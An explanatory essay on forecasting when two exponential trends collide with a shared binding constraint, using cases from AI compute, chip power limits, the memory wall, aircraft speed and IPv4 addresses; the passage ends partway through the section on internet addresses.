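# Forecasting when two growth trends collide against the same binding constraint

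## Two growth trends and one limit

Many forecasts of technology begin with a quantity that grows by about the same factor every year. On a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the axis multiply the quantity by equal amounts, this growth appears as a straight line, and the simplest forecast extends the line. Sometimes two such trends depend on the same limited resource, such as electricity, chips or money. They collide when continuing both would take more of the resource than exists, so at least one has to slow. A forecaster who expects a collision has to say when it will happen, which trend will slow and by how much.

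AI has several pairs of trends like this. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, has grown 5× a year since 2020 for the largest language models. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by only 2.5× a year. Those chips are used for both training and inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Training compute can outgrow the chip supply for a while if training runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer, but not forever.

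This matters for AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, because many of them rely on the growth of compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, projects that training systems will scale up about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, growing 3.55× a year. If spending on them stops rising, growth falls to the 1.4× a year that cheaper computing provides by itself, and another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

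### Doubling times and binding constraints

Growth by a fixed percentage each year is exponential, and its doubling time is constant. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) gives the usual rule of thumb for the doubling time in years, 70 divided by the yearly percentage. At 5% a year, a quantity doubles about every 14 years. The rule is inaccurate for growth as fast as AI's. For growth of 5× a year, an increase of 400%, it gives a doubling time of about two months, but the exact formula, ln 2 / ln 5, gives 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

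Bartlett also illustrated how such growth meets a limit. Bacteria that divide once a minute go into a bottle at 11:00 and fill it at noon. The bottle is half full at 11:59, but at 11:55 it is only 3% full, and the problem would be easy to miss. If the bacteria find three more bottles at 11:59, their total space quadruples, but they fill all four bottles by 12:02. Bartlett was responding to someone who had written to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, to say that the valley had no growth problem because it had 15 times as much open space as developed land. A bottle with 15 times as much empty space as filled space would be full in four minutes.

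Production combines several inputs, and at any moment one of them may be the binding constraint, meaning that its shortage limits output and more of any other input adds little. The term is common in development economics, where *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advised governments to find the binding constraint and relax it rather than work down a long list of reforms. For instance, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing by scrapping the tax if weak demand for investment, rather than a lack of savings, is limiting its growth.

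A shortage limits output less when other inputs can replace the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is near zero when production needs its inputs in fixed proportion. An AI chip answering a query is close to that case, because it must both do arithmetic and move data in from memory. The two can overlap, so Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes the total time to be whichever is longer. Faster arithmetic then saves no time if moving the data takes longer. Training time and the number of chips are much better substitutes. Epoch AI points out in its work on the length of training runs that a developer who cannot usefully train for longer can train on more chips.

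A course page at Stanford treats AI computing as a chain of chips, memory, energy and networks that grows only as fast as its weakest link. If inputs are needed in fixed proportion, the slowest-growing one eventually becomes the limit, but only once any surplus of it has run out. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for AI arithmetic grows 3.4× a year and its memory bandwidth (the amount of data the chips can move to and from memory each second) 4.1×. Bandwidth is currently the main bottleneck for inference, even though it is growing faster, because it started from further behind. If both rates hold, arithmetic will become the bottleneck later.

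### Three kinds of collision

Arithmetic and memory bandwidth are an example of a collision in which one needed input grows more slowly than another. Some of the faster-growing input goes unused, but the two don't compete, so the useful measure is how much slack the slower one still has. In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing about 4× a year through 2030, Epoch AI measured this slack for four inputs: power, chips, data and time, the last because some training steps have to happen in sequence. It estimated the largest training run that the likely supply of each input would allow. The study found that power was likely to bind first and chip manufacturing second, though the ranges were wide enough to overlap.

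In other collisions, two uses draw on one pool, and once the pool is full, each can grow only at the other's expense. The same study gives the example of American data centers. Their total capacity was about 40 gigawatts (GW), of which AI had about 3. At 15% growth a year, the total would reach roughly 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services, growing at 8%, would need 60 GW, leaving 30 for AI, a tenfold increase. But the amount left for AI is sensitive to the growth rate of the ordinary services. Forecasts for that rate ran up to 11% a year, which would leave AI only about 21 GW. Cloud companies could also decide that AI is more profitable and limit the other services instead, in which case the forecast for AI would be too low.

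A part can also grow faster than the whole that contains it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave a famous case in 1963. The number of scientists had grown by five orders of magnitude, far faster than the population, and Price saw that it could not manage two more. If it did, in a passage that The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* reprints, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". This kind of collision has the firmest ceiling, because a share cannot pass 100%. Either the part slows down or the whole speeds up. (The ceiling says nothing about how close to 100% the share will get, and for scientists the practical limit is obviously a good deal lower.)

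### The crossing date

The crossing date is the date at which projected demand for a resource equals its projected supply. Suppose that a use takes a share s of a pool today. The use grows by a factor a each year and the pool by a smaller factor b. After t years the share is s × (a/b)^t, and the use fills the pool when that reaches 1:

s × (a/b)^t = 1, so t = ln(1/s) / ln(a/b)

The top of the fraction is the remaining gap, and the bottom is how fast it closes. If a is no larger than b, the gap never closes, so there is no crossing date.

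In an invented example, a use takes up 10% of a pool and quadruples every year, while the pool doubles. The use reaches the size of the pool after t = ln 10 / ln 2, or 3.3 years. A logarithmic chart gives the same answer. The lines start one order of magnitude apart, and each year the use climbs 0.6 orders of magnitude and the pool climbs 0.3, so the gap shrinks by 0.3 a year. If the pool grows 2.5× a year instead of 2×, the crossing moves out to 4.9 years. Below are the crossing times for other values, with the use growing 4× a year throughout.

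| Pool's growth factor | Years to crossing, share now 5% | Share now 10% | Share now 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 3.5 | 22.4 | 17.2 | 12.1 |

The dates in the lower rows are not very reliable. When the two growth factors are close, a small error in either one, or in the starting share, moves the date by years. Near the top of the table, getting the starting share wrong by a factor of two moves the date by only a year. The last entry in the third row takes its numbers from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which uses them to illustrate the growing share of the two largest AI developers.

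When the growth factors are very far apart, the slower trend barely changes the date. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated when the cost of training one model would pass the GDP of the United States. They extended a trend in which the training compute of the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a growth factor of about 11.5 per year. The trend implied a model costing about $450 million at the end of 2021, or some 0.002% of GDP. With computing power per dollar held constant, the cost would pass GDP in June 2026. If it doubled every four years, the date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027.

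The first two of those dates have passed, and nobody has spent a year of American output on a model. Lohn and Musser were showing that the trend had to break, and they expected it to break well before the crossing, "within two to three years at the latest". A crossing date is best read as the latest time by which a trend must break if the growth factors are right. Demand can also depart from its trend for reasons unrelated to the pool. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons, and it also considers the automation of research as a possible cause.

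The formula leaves out the pool's other users. In the invented example, if they take 60% of the pool today, grow 1.5× a year and refuse to give anything up, the pool is full after 2.9 years instead of 3.3. The formula also assumes a pool that renews itself, such as a yearly supply of electricity. For a fixed stock that is gone once used, such as oil in the ground, Bartlett added up consumption over time and derived T = (1/k) × ln(kR/r + 1), where T is the number of years the stock lasts, R is the stock, r is the present yearly use and k is the yearly growth rate of that use. A stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts 36 years if use grows at 5% a year. This result assumes that consumption grows steadily until the last ton and then drops to zero, which doesn't happen in any real industry.

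A forecast of when a trend will reach a limit should include a range. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had been growing by 1.4× a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. At that rate, training runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval spans four years because the growth factor is estimated at between 1.3 and 1.5 and the limit could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months.

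### Telling the outcomes apart

People who study the same collision often disagree about how it ended, often because they are looking at different measures or different years. They first need to settle on the measure, the years that establish its old growth factor, and the years over which to judge the new one. Five years is a reasonable default for judging the new factor, counted from the crossing date or from the point where the measure left its old line, whichever came first. Dividing the logarithm of the new growth factor by the logarithm of the old one then gives the new slope on a logarithmic chart as a fraction of the old slope.

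- Stagnation is a result below 0.1. The measure has stopped growing or nearly stopped.
- Compromise is a result from 0.1 up to 0.8. It also covers a measure that kept its pace only because a rival use of the resource gave way.
- A new architecture needs a result of 0.8 or more, and a different design or technology that avoids the constraint has to be the cause.

The cut-offs are conventions, and others would work as long as forecasters choose them before seeing the data. None of the three headings covers the case where the supply of the old resource grows faster than the forecaster assumed, without a design change or a sacrifice by anyone. If that happens, the predicted crossing date was wrong and the collision has not happened yet.

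Lohn and Musser's trend is a good test case. Its growth factor was 11.5, and Epoch AI's figure for the years since 2020 is 5. The ratio of the logarithms, new to old, is 0.66, an intermediate value. The comparison is a little rough because the old trend came from selected landmark models of all kinds, while the newer one came from the largest language models. But the slowdown was already visible in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute implied by the old trend.

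The conclusion is different for capability, which sped up even though compute grew more slowly than the old trend required. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, its top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The choice of years can matter just as much. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. With 2023 as the old rate, the ratio is 0.51 and the case is a compromise. A forecaster who starts the chart in 2024 sees no break. Starting in 2024 is probably better, because the rush that followed ChatGPT makes 2023 a poor baseline. Even over the same years, the choice of unit can change the measured growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that over one recent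 year the world's compute capacity grew 2.6×, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×.

Price suspected in the early 1960s that the growth of science was about to stop, and people still dispute whether it has. The physicist David Goodstein argued in 1994 that the crunch had already come, whereas the Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* holds that science is still growing exponentially. These positions may not conflict, since the number of scientists can keep growing exponentially while progress per scientist falls.

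## The view that the scarcest input sets the pace

Some forecasters analyze a collision by identifying the scarcest input, forecasting its supply, and ignoring the other inputs. They reason that output can't outgrow the scarcest input for long. The idea comes from agriculture. Carl Sprengel proposed it around 1840, and the chemist Justus von Liebig later popularized it as the law of the minimum. Under this law, the nutrient in shortest supply relative to a crop's needs limits the crop's growth, so adding nitrogen to a field short of phosphorus doesn't help.

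Stanford's course page applies the law to AI in a small calculator. By default, chip production grows 45% a year, network capacity 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy 15%, while demand grows 310%. The calculator picks the smallest of the four supply figures, so usable compute grows 15% a year. The page describes the calculator as a teaching toy, partly because it treats the inputs as independent even though more chips need more energy. The calculator also mixes units, because the bandwidth figure is the improvement from one generation of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to the next, while the chip figure is growth in the total arithmetic capacity made in a year. A buyer who needs more total bandwidth can buy more chips, so anyone using the minimum rule should measure every input as a total.

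The law of the minimum is approximate even for living things, because a good supply of one factor can sometimes make up for part of a shortage of another. The more it can do so, the less reliable the law is.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers have their own version. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer, argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a fraction f of the running time benefits from an improvement, and that fraction runs S times faster, then

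speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor. Many processors can share 95 of those hours, but the other 5 are steps that must happen in sequence. Ten processors cut the 95 hours to 9.5, for a total of 14.5 hours and a speedup of 6.9. A hundred processors cut the total to 5.95 hours, a speedup of 16.8. The total stays above 5 hours however many processors are added, so the speedup never reaches 20.

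If the number of processors grows 4× a year, starting from one, the job's speed grows 3.5× in the first year, 2.6× in the second, and then 1.7×, 1.2× and 1.05× in the next three. A forecaster with only the first year's data would see a trend almost as steep as the growth in processors, even though 5% of the job was sequential from the beginning.

The usual objection to Amdahl's law, made by the computer scientist John Gustafson in 1988, is that people who get a bigger machine tend to give it a bigger job. If the sequential part still takes 5% of the time on the bigger machine, and the parallel part expands to fill the rest, a hundred processors do about 95 times as much work as one. Both calculations are correct, but Amdahl held the job fixed while Gustafson held the running time fixed, so a forecaster has to find out which one the users will hold fixed.

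### How far one input can replace another

Economists have a formula that covers the whole range from no substitution to perfect substitution. For two inputs A and B with equal weights, output Y is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which the formula keeps constant. As σ approaches zero, Y becomes the smaller of A and B, which is Liebig's law. At σ = 1 the formula turns into Y = √(A × B). In the table below, both inputs start at 1, then A grows 4× a year and B never grows at all.

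| Elasticity | Output after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 17 | 89 | 512 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | none |
| 2 | 2.25 | 272 | 263,000 | none |

Below an elasticity of one, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks toward zero as A grows, and output cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times B. At an elasticity of exactly one, output doubles every year even though B stays fixed. Above one, output growth speeds up and approaches A's rate of 4× a year. With an elasticity of 2, it reaches 3.8× in the fifth year.

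The minimum rule therefore gives the right long-run growth rate for any elasticity below one, although it gives the right level of output only when the elasticity is zero. At an elasticity of one or above, the rule is false. If B grew 10% a year instead of standing still, output would eventually grow 10% a year too. But convergence can be slow. At an elasticity of 0.9, output is still growing 30% in the tenth year, so a forecaster who applied the rule from the first day would have been wrong for a decade.

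So a defender of the rule needs evidence that real elasticities are well below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, offer some for the economy as a whole. They model production as a large set of essential tasks with an elasticity of 0.3 between them, and call the slow tasks "weak links". Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because the capital-labor estimates also reflect firms moving tasks from workers to machines.

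Their more striking evidence is computers' share of income in American private business, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. When the elasticity is below one, the price of an increasingly plentiful input falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks. The rise in the 1990s is hard to reconcile with a constant elasticity of 0.3, but it lasted only a few years, and the decline has gone on for about 25.

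### Clock speed and the power budget

The strongest evidence for the minimum rule in the history of computing comes from the processor's clock, which sets how many steps a chip takes each second. For decades designers packed more transistors onto each chip and ran them at higher frequencies. Both trends shared the same limit, the power a chip can use before it overheats.

They didn't collide sooner because of a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard and his coauthors worked out in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is

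power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Each new generation of chips made transistors about 0.7 times as long and as wide, so twice as many fit in the same area. Under Dennard's rule, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their old values, and frequency rises by 40%. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. With twice as many transistors each using half the power, the chip's total power stays the same, so each generation had more transistors and a faster clock without producing more heat.

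All of this depended on voltage continuing to fall, and it ended because leakage limited further reductions. A transistor switches on when its voltage passes a threshold, and a chip with a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to stay fast. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volt reduction in the threshold. Past some point, lowering the voltage wastes more power than it saves. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) reports that the industry's 2010 roadmap had voltage falling by 38% over the next five generations, compared with the 82% that Dennard's rule required.

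With voltage stuck, doubling the transistors and raising the frequency by 40% doubles the chip's power every generation. Even at a constant frequency, power rises by about 40%. Power could not keep growing this way, so the rapid rise in clock frequency ended. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, says on its company blog that this happened in the mid-2000s at around 3 GHz, or 3 billion cycles a second. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, had warned that power densities were heading toward those of a nuclear reactor's core. If frequency had kept rising 40% every two years, chips would have reached nearly 100 GHz by 2025. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 peaked at 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts.

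Designers turned to chips with several processors, or cores. By the power formula, two cores at 80% of the old frequency and voltage use 2 × 0.8³, or 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed, and can do up to 1.6 times the work. Amdahl's law limits the gain, since a program with a long sequential part can't use the second core for much.

The speed of a single program shows both effects. It grew about 52% a year from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. Growth then fell to 23% a year, and to 12% after about 2011, when Amdahl's law began to limit it. By the late 2010s it was around 3%. On a logarithmic chart, the slopes for these three slower periods are 0.49, 0.27 and 0.07 of the original slope. Clock frequency stagnated almost at once, while program speed grew at intermediate rates for more than a decade before stagnating too.

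### The dark silicon forecast

By 2011 chip designers were hoping for processors with hundreds or thousands of cores. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked how much speed those cores could deliver if the power budget stayed fixed. They took the properties of future transistors from the roadmap and, separately, from a more cautious set of projections. They derived the best performance a core could offer for a given power and area from 20 existing processors. They then searched for the arrangement of cores that ran each of 12 highly parallel test programs fastest within 125 watts, adding cores until power or space ran out.

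Under the roadmap's transistor projections, the average program in 2024 would run 7.9 times as fast as on a four-core chip of the 2008 generation. Five doublings would have made it 32 times as fast. The paper's "nearly 24-fold gap" is the difference between these two figures, but the shortfall is about a factor of four. The cautious projections gave a speedup of only 3.7×. Engineers call the part of a chip that must stay switched off dark silicon. Under the roadmap's assumptions, it would make up 21% of the chip at the generation expected around 2012 and more than half by the last generation.

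Both power and parallelism limited the speedup. When the researchers allowed up to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still gained no more than about tenfold, because they couldn't keep enough cores busy. When they instead kept the power limit and made the programs 99% parallel, most reached a speedup of only about 15. Even if a forecaster had correctly identified power as the binding constraint, another would have taken over almost immediately once power was relaxed.

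Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also warned that chipmakers might lose their reason to pay for new generations within three to five years, which could end Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip. That didn't happen. Slides from Georgia Tech (2024) list GPU chips with 7.1 billion transistors in 2014, 21.1 billion in 2017 and 54.2 billion in 2020, a doubling about every two years. The 125-watt budget didn't last either. AMD's largest server processor of 2024 has 192 cores and a 500-watt budget. Buyers were willing to pay for more power and cooling, which a study with a fixed power budget can't capture.

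When the paper replaced its general-purpose programs with a graphics task, ray tracing, the best chip had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark. The paper used this result to explain why existing graphics chips already had so many cores. In hindsight it was the paper's most useful result, because the computing that later grew fastest was much more like ray tracing than like the twelve test programs.

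Other engineers had doubts from the start. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, argued that switching cores off was a poor and avoidable response to the power problem. Esmaeilzadeh, the forecast's lead author, was also careful about its scope. When Muehlhauser (2013), in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, asked how likely a breakthrough was, Esmaeilzadeh said that no technology was ready to replace large-scale silicon manufacturing, and named specialized chips, including GPUs, as a promising direction. The power limit remains, and *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) still starts chip design from the premise that nobody can safely power a whole chip at once.

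### Aircraft speed

Aircraft speed is a second case, in which the trend stopped more completely but for messier reasons. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956. That year a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, added 19 years' worth of progress in one flight, and after that the record rose by 129 mph a year. It passed 2,000 mph in the 1960s. In July 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71, reached 2,193 mph, and no crewed jet has beaten it in the 50 years since. If the record had kept rising by 129 mph a year after 1976, it would now be about 8,600 mph.

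People at the time made expensive decisions on the assumption that speeds would keep rising. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, and the American government chose Boeing in 1966 to build an airliner that would fly at 2.7 times that speed. Boeing designed its 747 to convert easily to carrying freight because it expected supersonic aircraft to take the passengers. The expectation persisted long after the trend ended. *Shortcuts to the Future*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a later Air Force study, Forecast II, which listed hypersonic aircraft and aerospace planes among the systems possible after 2000. The magazine judged that many of the study's ideas were moving from possible to probable.

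Several limits on aircraft speed arrived close together, and heat was the hardest. When an aircraft brings air to rest against its skin, the air's absolute temperature rises by a factor of 1 + 0.2M², where M is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At cruising height the air is at about −56 °C. An ordinary airliner at M = 0.85 warms it to about −25 °C, and Concorde at M = 2 warmed it to nearly 120 °C, which is close to what ordinary aluminum alloys can withstand for long. At the SR-71's record speed the air reached more than 400 °C, so its builders used titanium.

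Fuel and noise mattered more to airlines. Shock waves add drag above the speed of sound, and Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. The shock waves also reach the ground as a boom. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which removed most of the routes that might have paid for the aircraft. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971. Only two airlines bought Concorde, and both retired it in 2003. According to AirlineGeeks' *The Jetstream and Transatlantic Speed Records* (2023), passenger aircraft today normally fly at 800 to 900 km/h, about the same as the first successful jet airliners of the late 1950s.

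Flying faster raised fuel costs, which made fares harder to cut, and the airlines chose cheap fares. The result was stagnation in speed by any reasonable cut-off, as the minimum rule predicts. It is much less clear that anyone could have applied the rule in 1960. A forecaster would have had to know that fuel costs and noise would limit airliners long before heat did. They would also have had to choose the right measure of speed, since a rocket-powered research plane, the X-15, reached about 4,500 mph in 1967. Over longer periods the rule does worse. AI Impacts found at least seven sudden jumps in the history of the fastest Atlantic crossings, each worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The first non-stop flight was worth more than a hundred years, and a forecaster who reasoned from the limits of ships would have missed it.

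### Computing kept improving anyway

The obvious objection to the clock-speed case is that computing as a whole kept improving after 2005, as transistor counts continued to double and supercomputers built on graphics chips got faster. If the scarcest input sets the pace, then clock speed can't have been the scarcest input for computing in general.

That is correct, and it limits what the case can prove. A program whose steps must happen in order needs clock speed and cores in nearly fixed proportion, and the speed of such programs improved more slowly, as the minimum rule implies. For work that splits easily, more cores are an excellent substitute for faster ones. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, by Dally, Turakhia and Han, describes a chip for assembling genomes that is up to 15,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The paper attributes most of the gains from such specialized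 chips to parallelism, which keeps increasing speed until memory becomes the limit.

A defender of the rule can reply that specialization only postpones the limit. A 2019 lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separated the gains of specialized chips into those from better design and those from better transistors, and attributed almost all of the true gains to the transistors. If so, designers have been relying on the input that hadn't yet stalled. This is a fair point about the long run, but it would have been little help to someone in 2005 forecasting how much computing there would be in 2025.

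Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, has a better reply, which is to look at what the computing was for. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s and are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Slides from a talk at Stanford (2026) push this to the limit. Software is 2% of GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the economy only about 2% richer. (The exact figure depends on the elasticity. The constant-elasticity formula gives 2% at 0.5 and about 0.9% at 0.3.)

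But the software example assumes a fixed list of tasks, and historically that list has changed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had been confined since 1950 to the tasks they already did then, 87% of the productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is uncertain because they measured automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over. Still, they attribute most of the growth to moving work from people, the slow input, to machines, the fast one. The weak links slowed growth each year but did not determine how far productivity eventually rose.

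How much the scarcest input matters then depends on how fast people can stop needing it. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the last weak links disappear and income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks, but some of the disagreement is about speed. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, summarized in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode even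 while bottlenecks remain, if automation is fast enough.

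## The view that users adapt and growth slows

A shortage rarely stops output completely. People who depend on the scarce resource respond to higher prices, queues or stricter rules by changing what they do. Forecasters who put most weight on this adaptation expect both trends to continue, but more slowly.

Suppose that demand for a computing service would grow 50% a year at a constant price, while the resource it runs on grows only 10%. Once the spare capacity is used up, the price rises, and the users who gain least from the service drop out first. If doubling the price halves demand, the price has to rise by a factor of 1.5/1.1 each year, or 36%, to keep demand equal to supply.

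A rising price also makes it worth economizing. In growth factors,

growth of the service = growth of the resource × growth of service per unit of resource

If designers get 15% more out of each unit every year, the service grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.15, or 26.5% a year, and its price rises only 19% a year. On a logarithmic chart, the new slope is 58% of the old one, which counts as a compromise.

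Extra supply arrives last because expanding takes time. With a lead time of three years, a producer who orders enough to meet today's demand will open when demand at the old price is 3.4 times as large. If the producer orders much more, the new supply may arrive just as users have learned to manage with less, and the price will then collapse.

Some adaptation is reasonable to expect in almost any collision, because the price can rise and the least valuable uses can drop out without anyone inventing anything or agreeing on a plan. The 15% is the doubtful number in the example, because some savings can recur every year but others work only once. When designers run out of both, the service grows only as fast as the resource, at 10%.

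### The memory wall

The best-known forecast of a collision in computing concerned processors and main memory. Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, a short note that appeared in print in March 1995, took processors to be getting 80% faster each year and DRAM, the chips that make up main memory, only 7% faster. A processor avoids most trips to DRAM by keeping copies of data in a cache, a small, fast memory close by. The average time to get a piece of data is

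t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

where p is the probability that the data is in the cache, t_c is the time to read the cache and t_m is the time to read DRAM. Wulf and McKee assumed that caches would speed up along with processors, so t_c stays at one processor cycle. Measured in cycles, t_m then grows by 1.80/1.07, or 1.68× a year.

They assumed a cache that never ran out of room, so the only misses came from data the program had not used before, which they put at 1% of accesses. Starting from a DRAM access that took 4 cycles, the average access would take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average passes 5 cycles, memory alone determines how fast a program runs, and a faster processor doesn't help. On these figures, that happens in late 2003. With a miss rate of 0.2% it happens in 11 or 12 years, and with 10% in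 less than five. A fiftyfold difference in the miss rate moves the date by only seven or eight years because the two trends grew at such different rates.

Wulf and McKee knew of ways to speed up memory access, including some of their own, but called them "one-time boosts". If the gap between two trends widens by a factor r each year, an improvement by a factor G delays the crossing by ln G / ln r years. Here r is 1.68, so making memory twice as fast delays the crossing by 16 months. They also pointed out that every similar forecast in the previous thirty years had failed because of some unstated assumption, and wrote that "our prediction of the memory wall is probably wrong too".

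Designers responded mostly by extending existing techniques. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) credits the delay to caches, which grew from kilobytes to megabytes and gained extra levels. Processors also got better at prefetching, which means guessing what data a program will need and requesting it early. Multithreading lets a processor work on another task while the first one waits, which raises total output but doesn't speed up either task.

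Prefetching and multithreading overlap many delays without shortening any of them. To use the full bandwidth, the amount of data in transit at any moment must equal the bandwidth multiplied by the delay. UT Austin's *The Multicore Era* (2025) calculates this amount for a recent server with a bandwidth of 307.2 gigabytes a second and a delay of 107 nanoseconds. It is about 32,870 bytes, or 513 blocks of 64 bytes, roughly nine for each core. Each core can keep track of 16 blocks, so a program that spreads its requests across the cores can use nearly all the bandwidth. But a program that has to read one address to find the next has only one request in progress, and it gets about 0.6 gigabytes a second from the same machine.

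Patterson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *A Case for Intelligent RAM*, measured how much of a processor chip existed only to make up for slow memory. These parts took up 37% of the area and 77% of the transistors in Digital's Alpha 21164, and 64% and 88% in Intel's Pentium Pro. Even so, a database program and a matrix calculation on the Alpha spent about three-quarters of their time fetching instructions and data. The chip could in principle finish four instructions per cycle, but these programs took at least three cycles per instruction.

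The same measurements show what was wrong with the forecast. For every 1,000 instructions, the database program accessed main memory 13 times and the matrix calculation 23 times, while two standard sets of test programs hardly accessed it at all. Anton Ertl, in TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, argues that the paper's main error was assuming a fixed miss rate. A program reads each piece of data for the first time only once, so the number of unavoidable misses depends on how much memory the program uses and hardly at all on how long it runs. Reading a gigabyte for the first time takes the same few moments whether the program then works on it for a minute or a day. Programmers who knew about the problem also rewrote their software to reuse data while it was still in the cache. Ertl accepts that the gap was real and that some programs do hit the memory wall, but he doesn't accept that all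 programs eventually must.

Memory delays shrank more slowly than Wulf and McKee assumed. *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems* (2022) surveyed manufacturers' datasheets and found that the main delays inside DRAM chips shrank by about 3% a year from 1970 to 2000 and by only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2015. According to *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017), DRAM capacity grew 128-fold between 1999 and 2017 and bandwidth 20-fold, while the delay improved only 1.3-fold.

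Processor improvement slowed when the power limit stopped the rise in clock speeds, and this prevented a much wider gap. If processors had kept improving by 80% a year, a DRAM access would have taken nearly 10,000 cycles by 2010. *Tiered-Latency DRAM* (2018) puts the actual figure in the hundreds. The performance of single programs did leave its old trend in the early 2000s, close to the date the formula gives. A forecaster who relied on the paper would therefore have been roughly right about the date but mostly wrong about the cause.

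Hiding the delay also shifted the limit to bandwidth. In *Memory Bandwidth Limitations of Future Microprocessors*, Kägi, Goodman and Burger (1996) simulated processors that used these techniques aggressively and found that the processors generally lost more cycles to insufficient bandwidth than to delay. One reason, they wrote in *Limited Bandwidth to Affect Processor Design*, is that many of the techniques fetch more data than the program needs. Bandwidth is also the memory limit that matters most for AI chips. The compromise worked for programs that reuse their data or can request it early, but for others it mostly replaced delay with a shortage of bandwidth.

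### Internet addresses

The internet's original addressing system, IPv4, uses 32-bit addresses, which limits it to about 4.3 billion. By 1992, engineers could see that this was too few to give every device its own address. They designed a successor, IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses are practically unlimited. According to Huston's *IP Addresses through 2025* (2026), they thought this was the only way to connect so many devices. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011, and the regional registries had handed out nearly all of theirs by the end of 2021. The number allocated has hardly changed since 2020 and stands at 3.69 billion. Yet more than 30 billion devices are now online, sharing about 3 billion addresses.

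Devices share public internet addresses through network address translation (NAT). A home router has one public address, and the phones and laptops behind it have private ones that work only inside the home network. When a phone asks for a web page, the router replaces the phone's address with its own and adds a 16-bit port number to identify the connection. When the page comes back to that port, the router looks up the number in a table and passes the page to the phone. Mobile operators do the same for large numbers of customers, and a customer who isn't online needs no public address.

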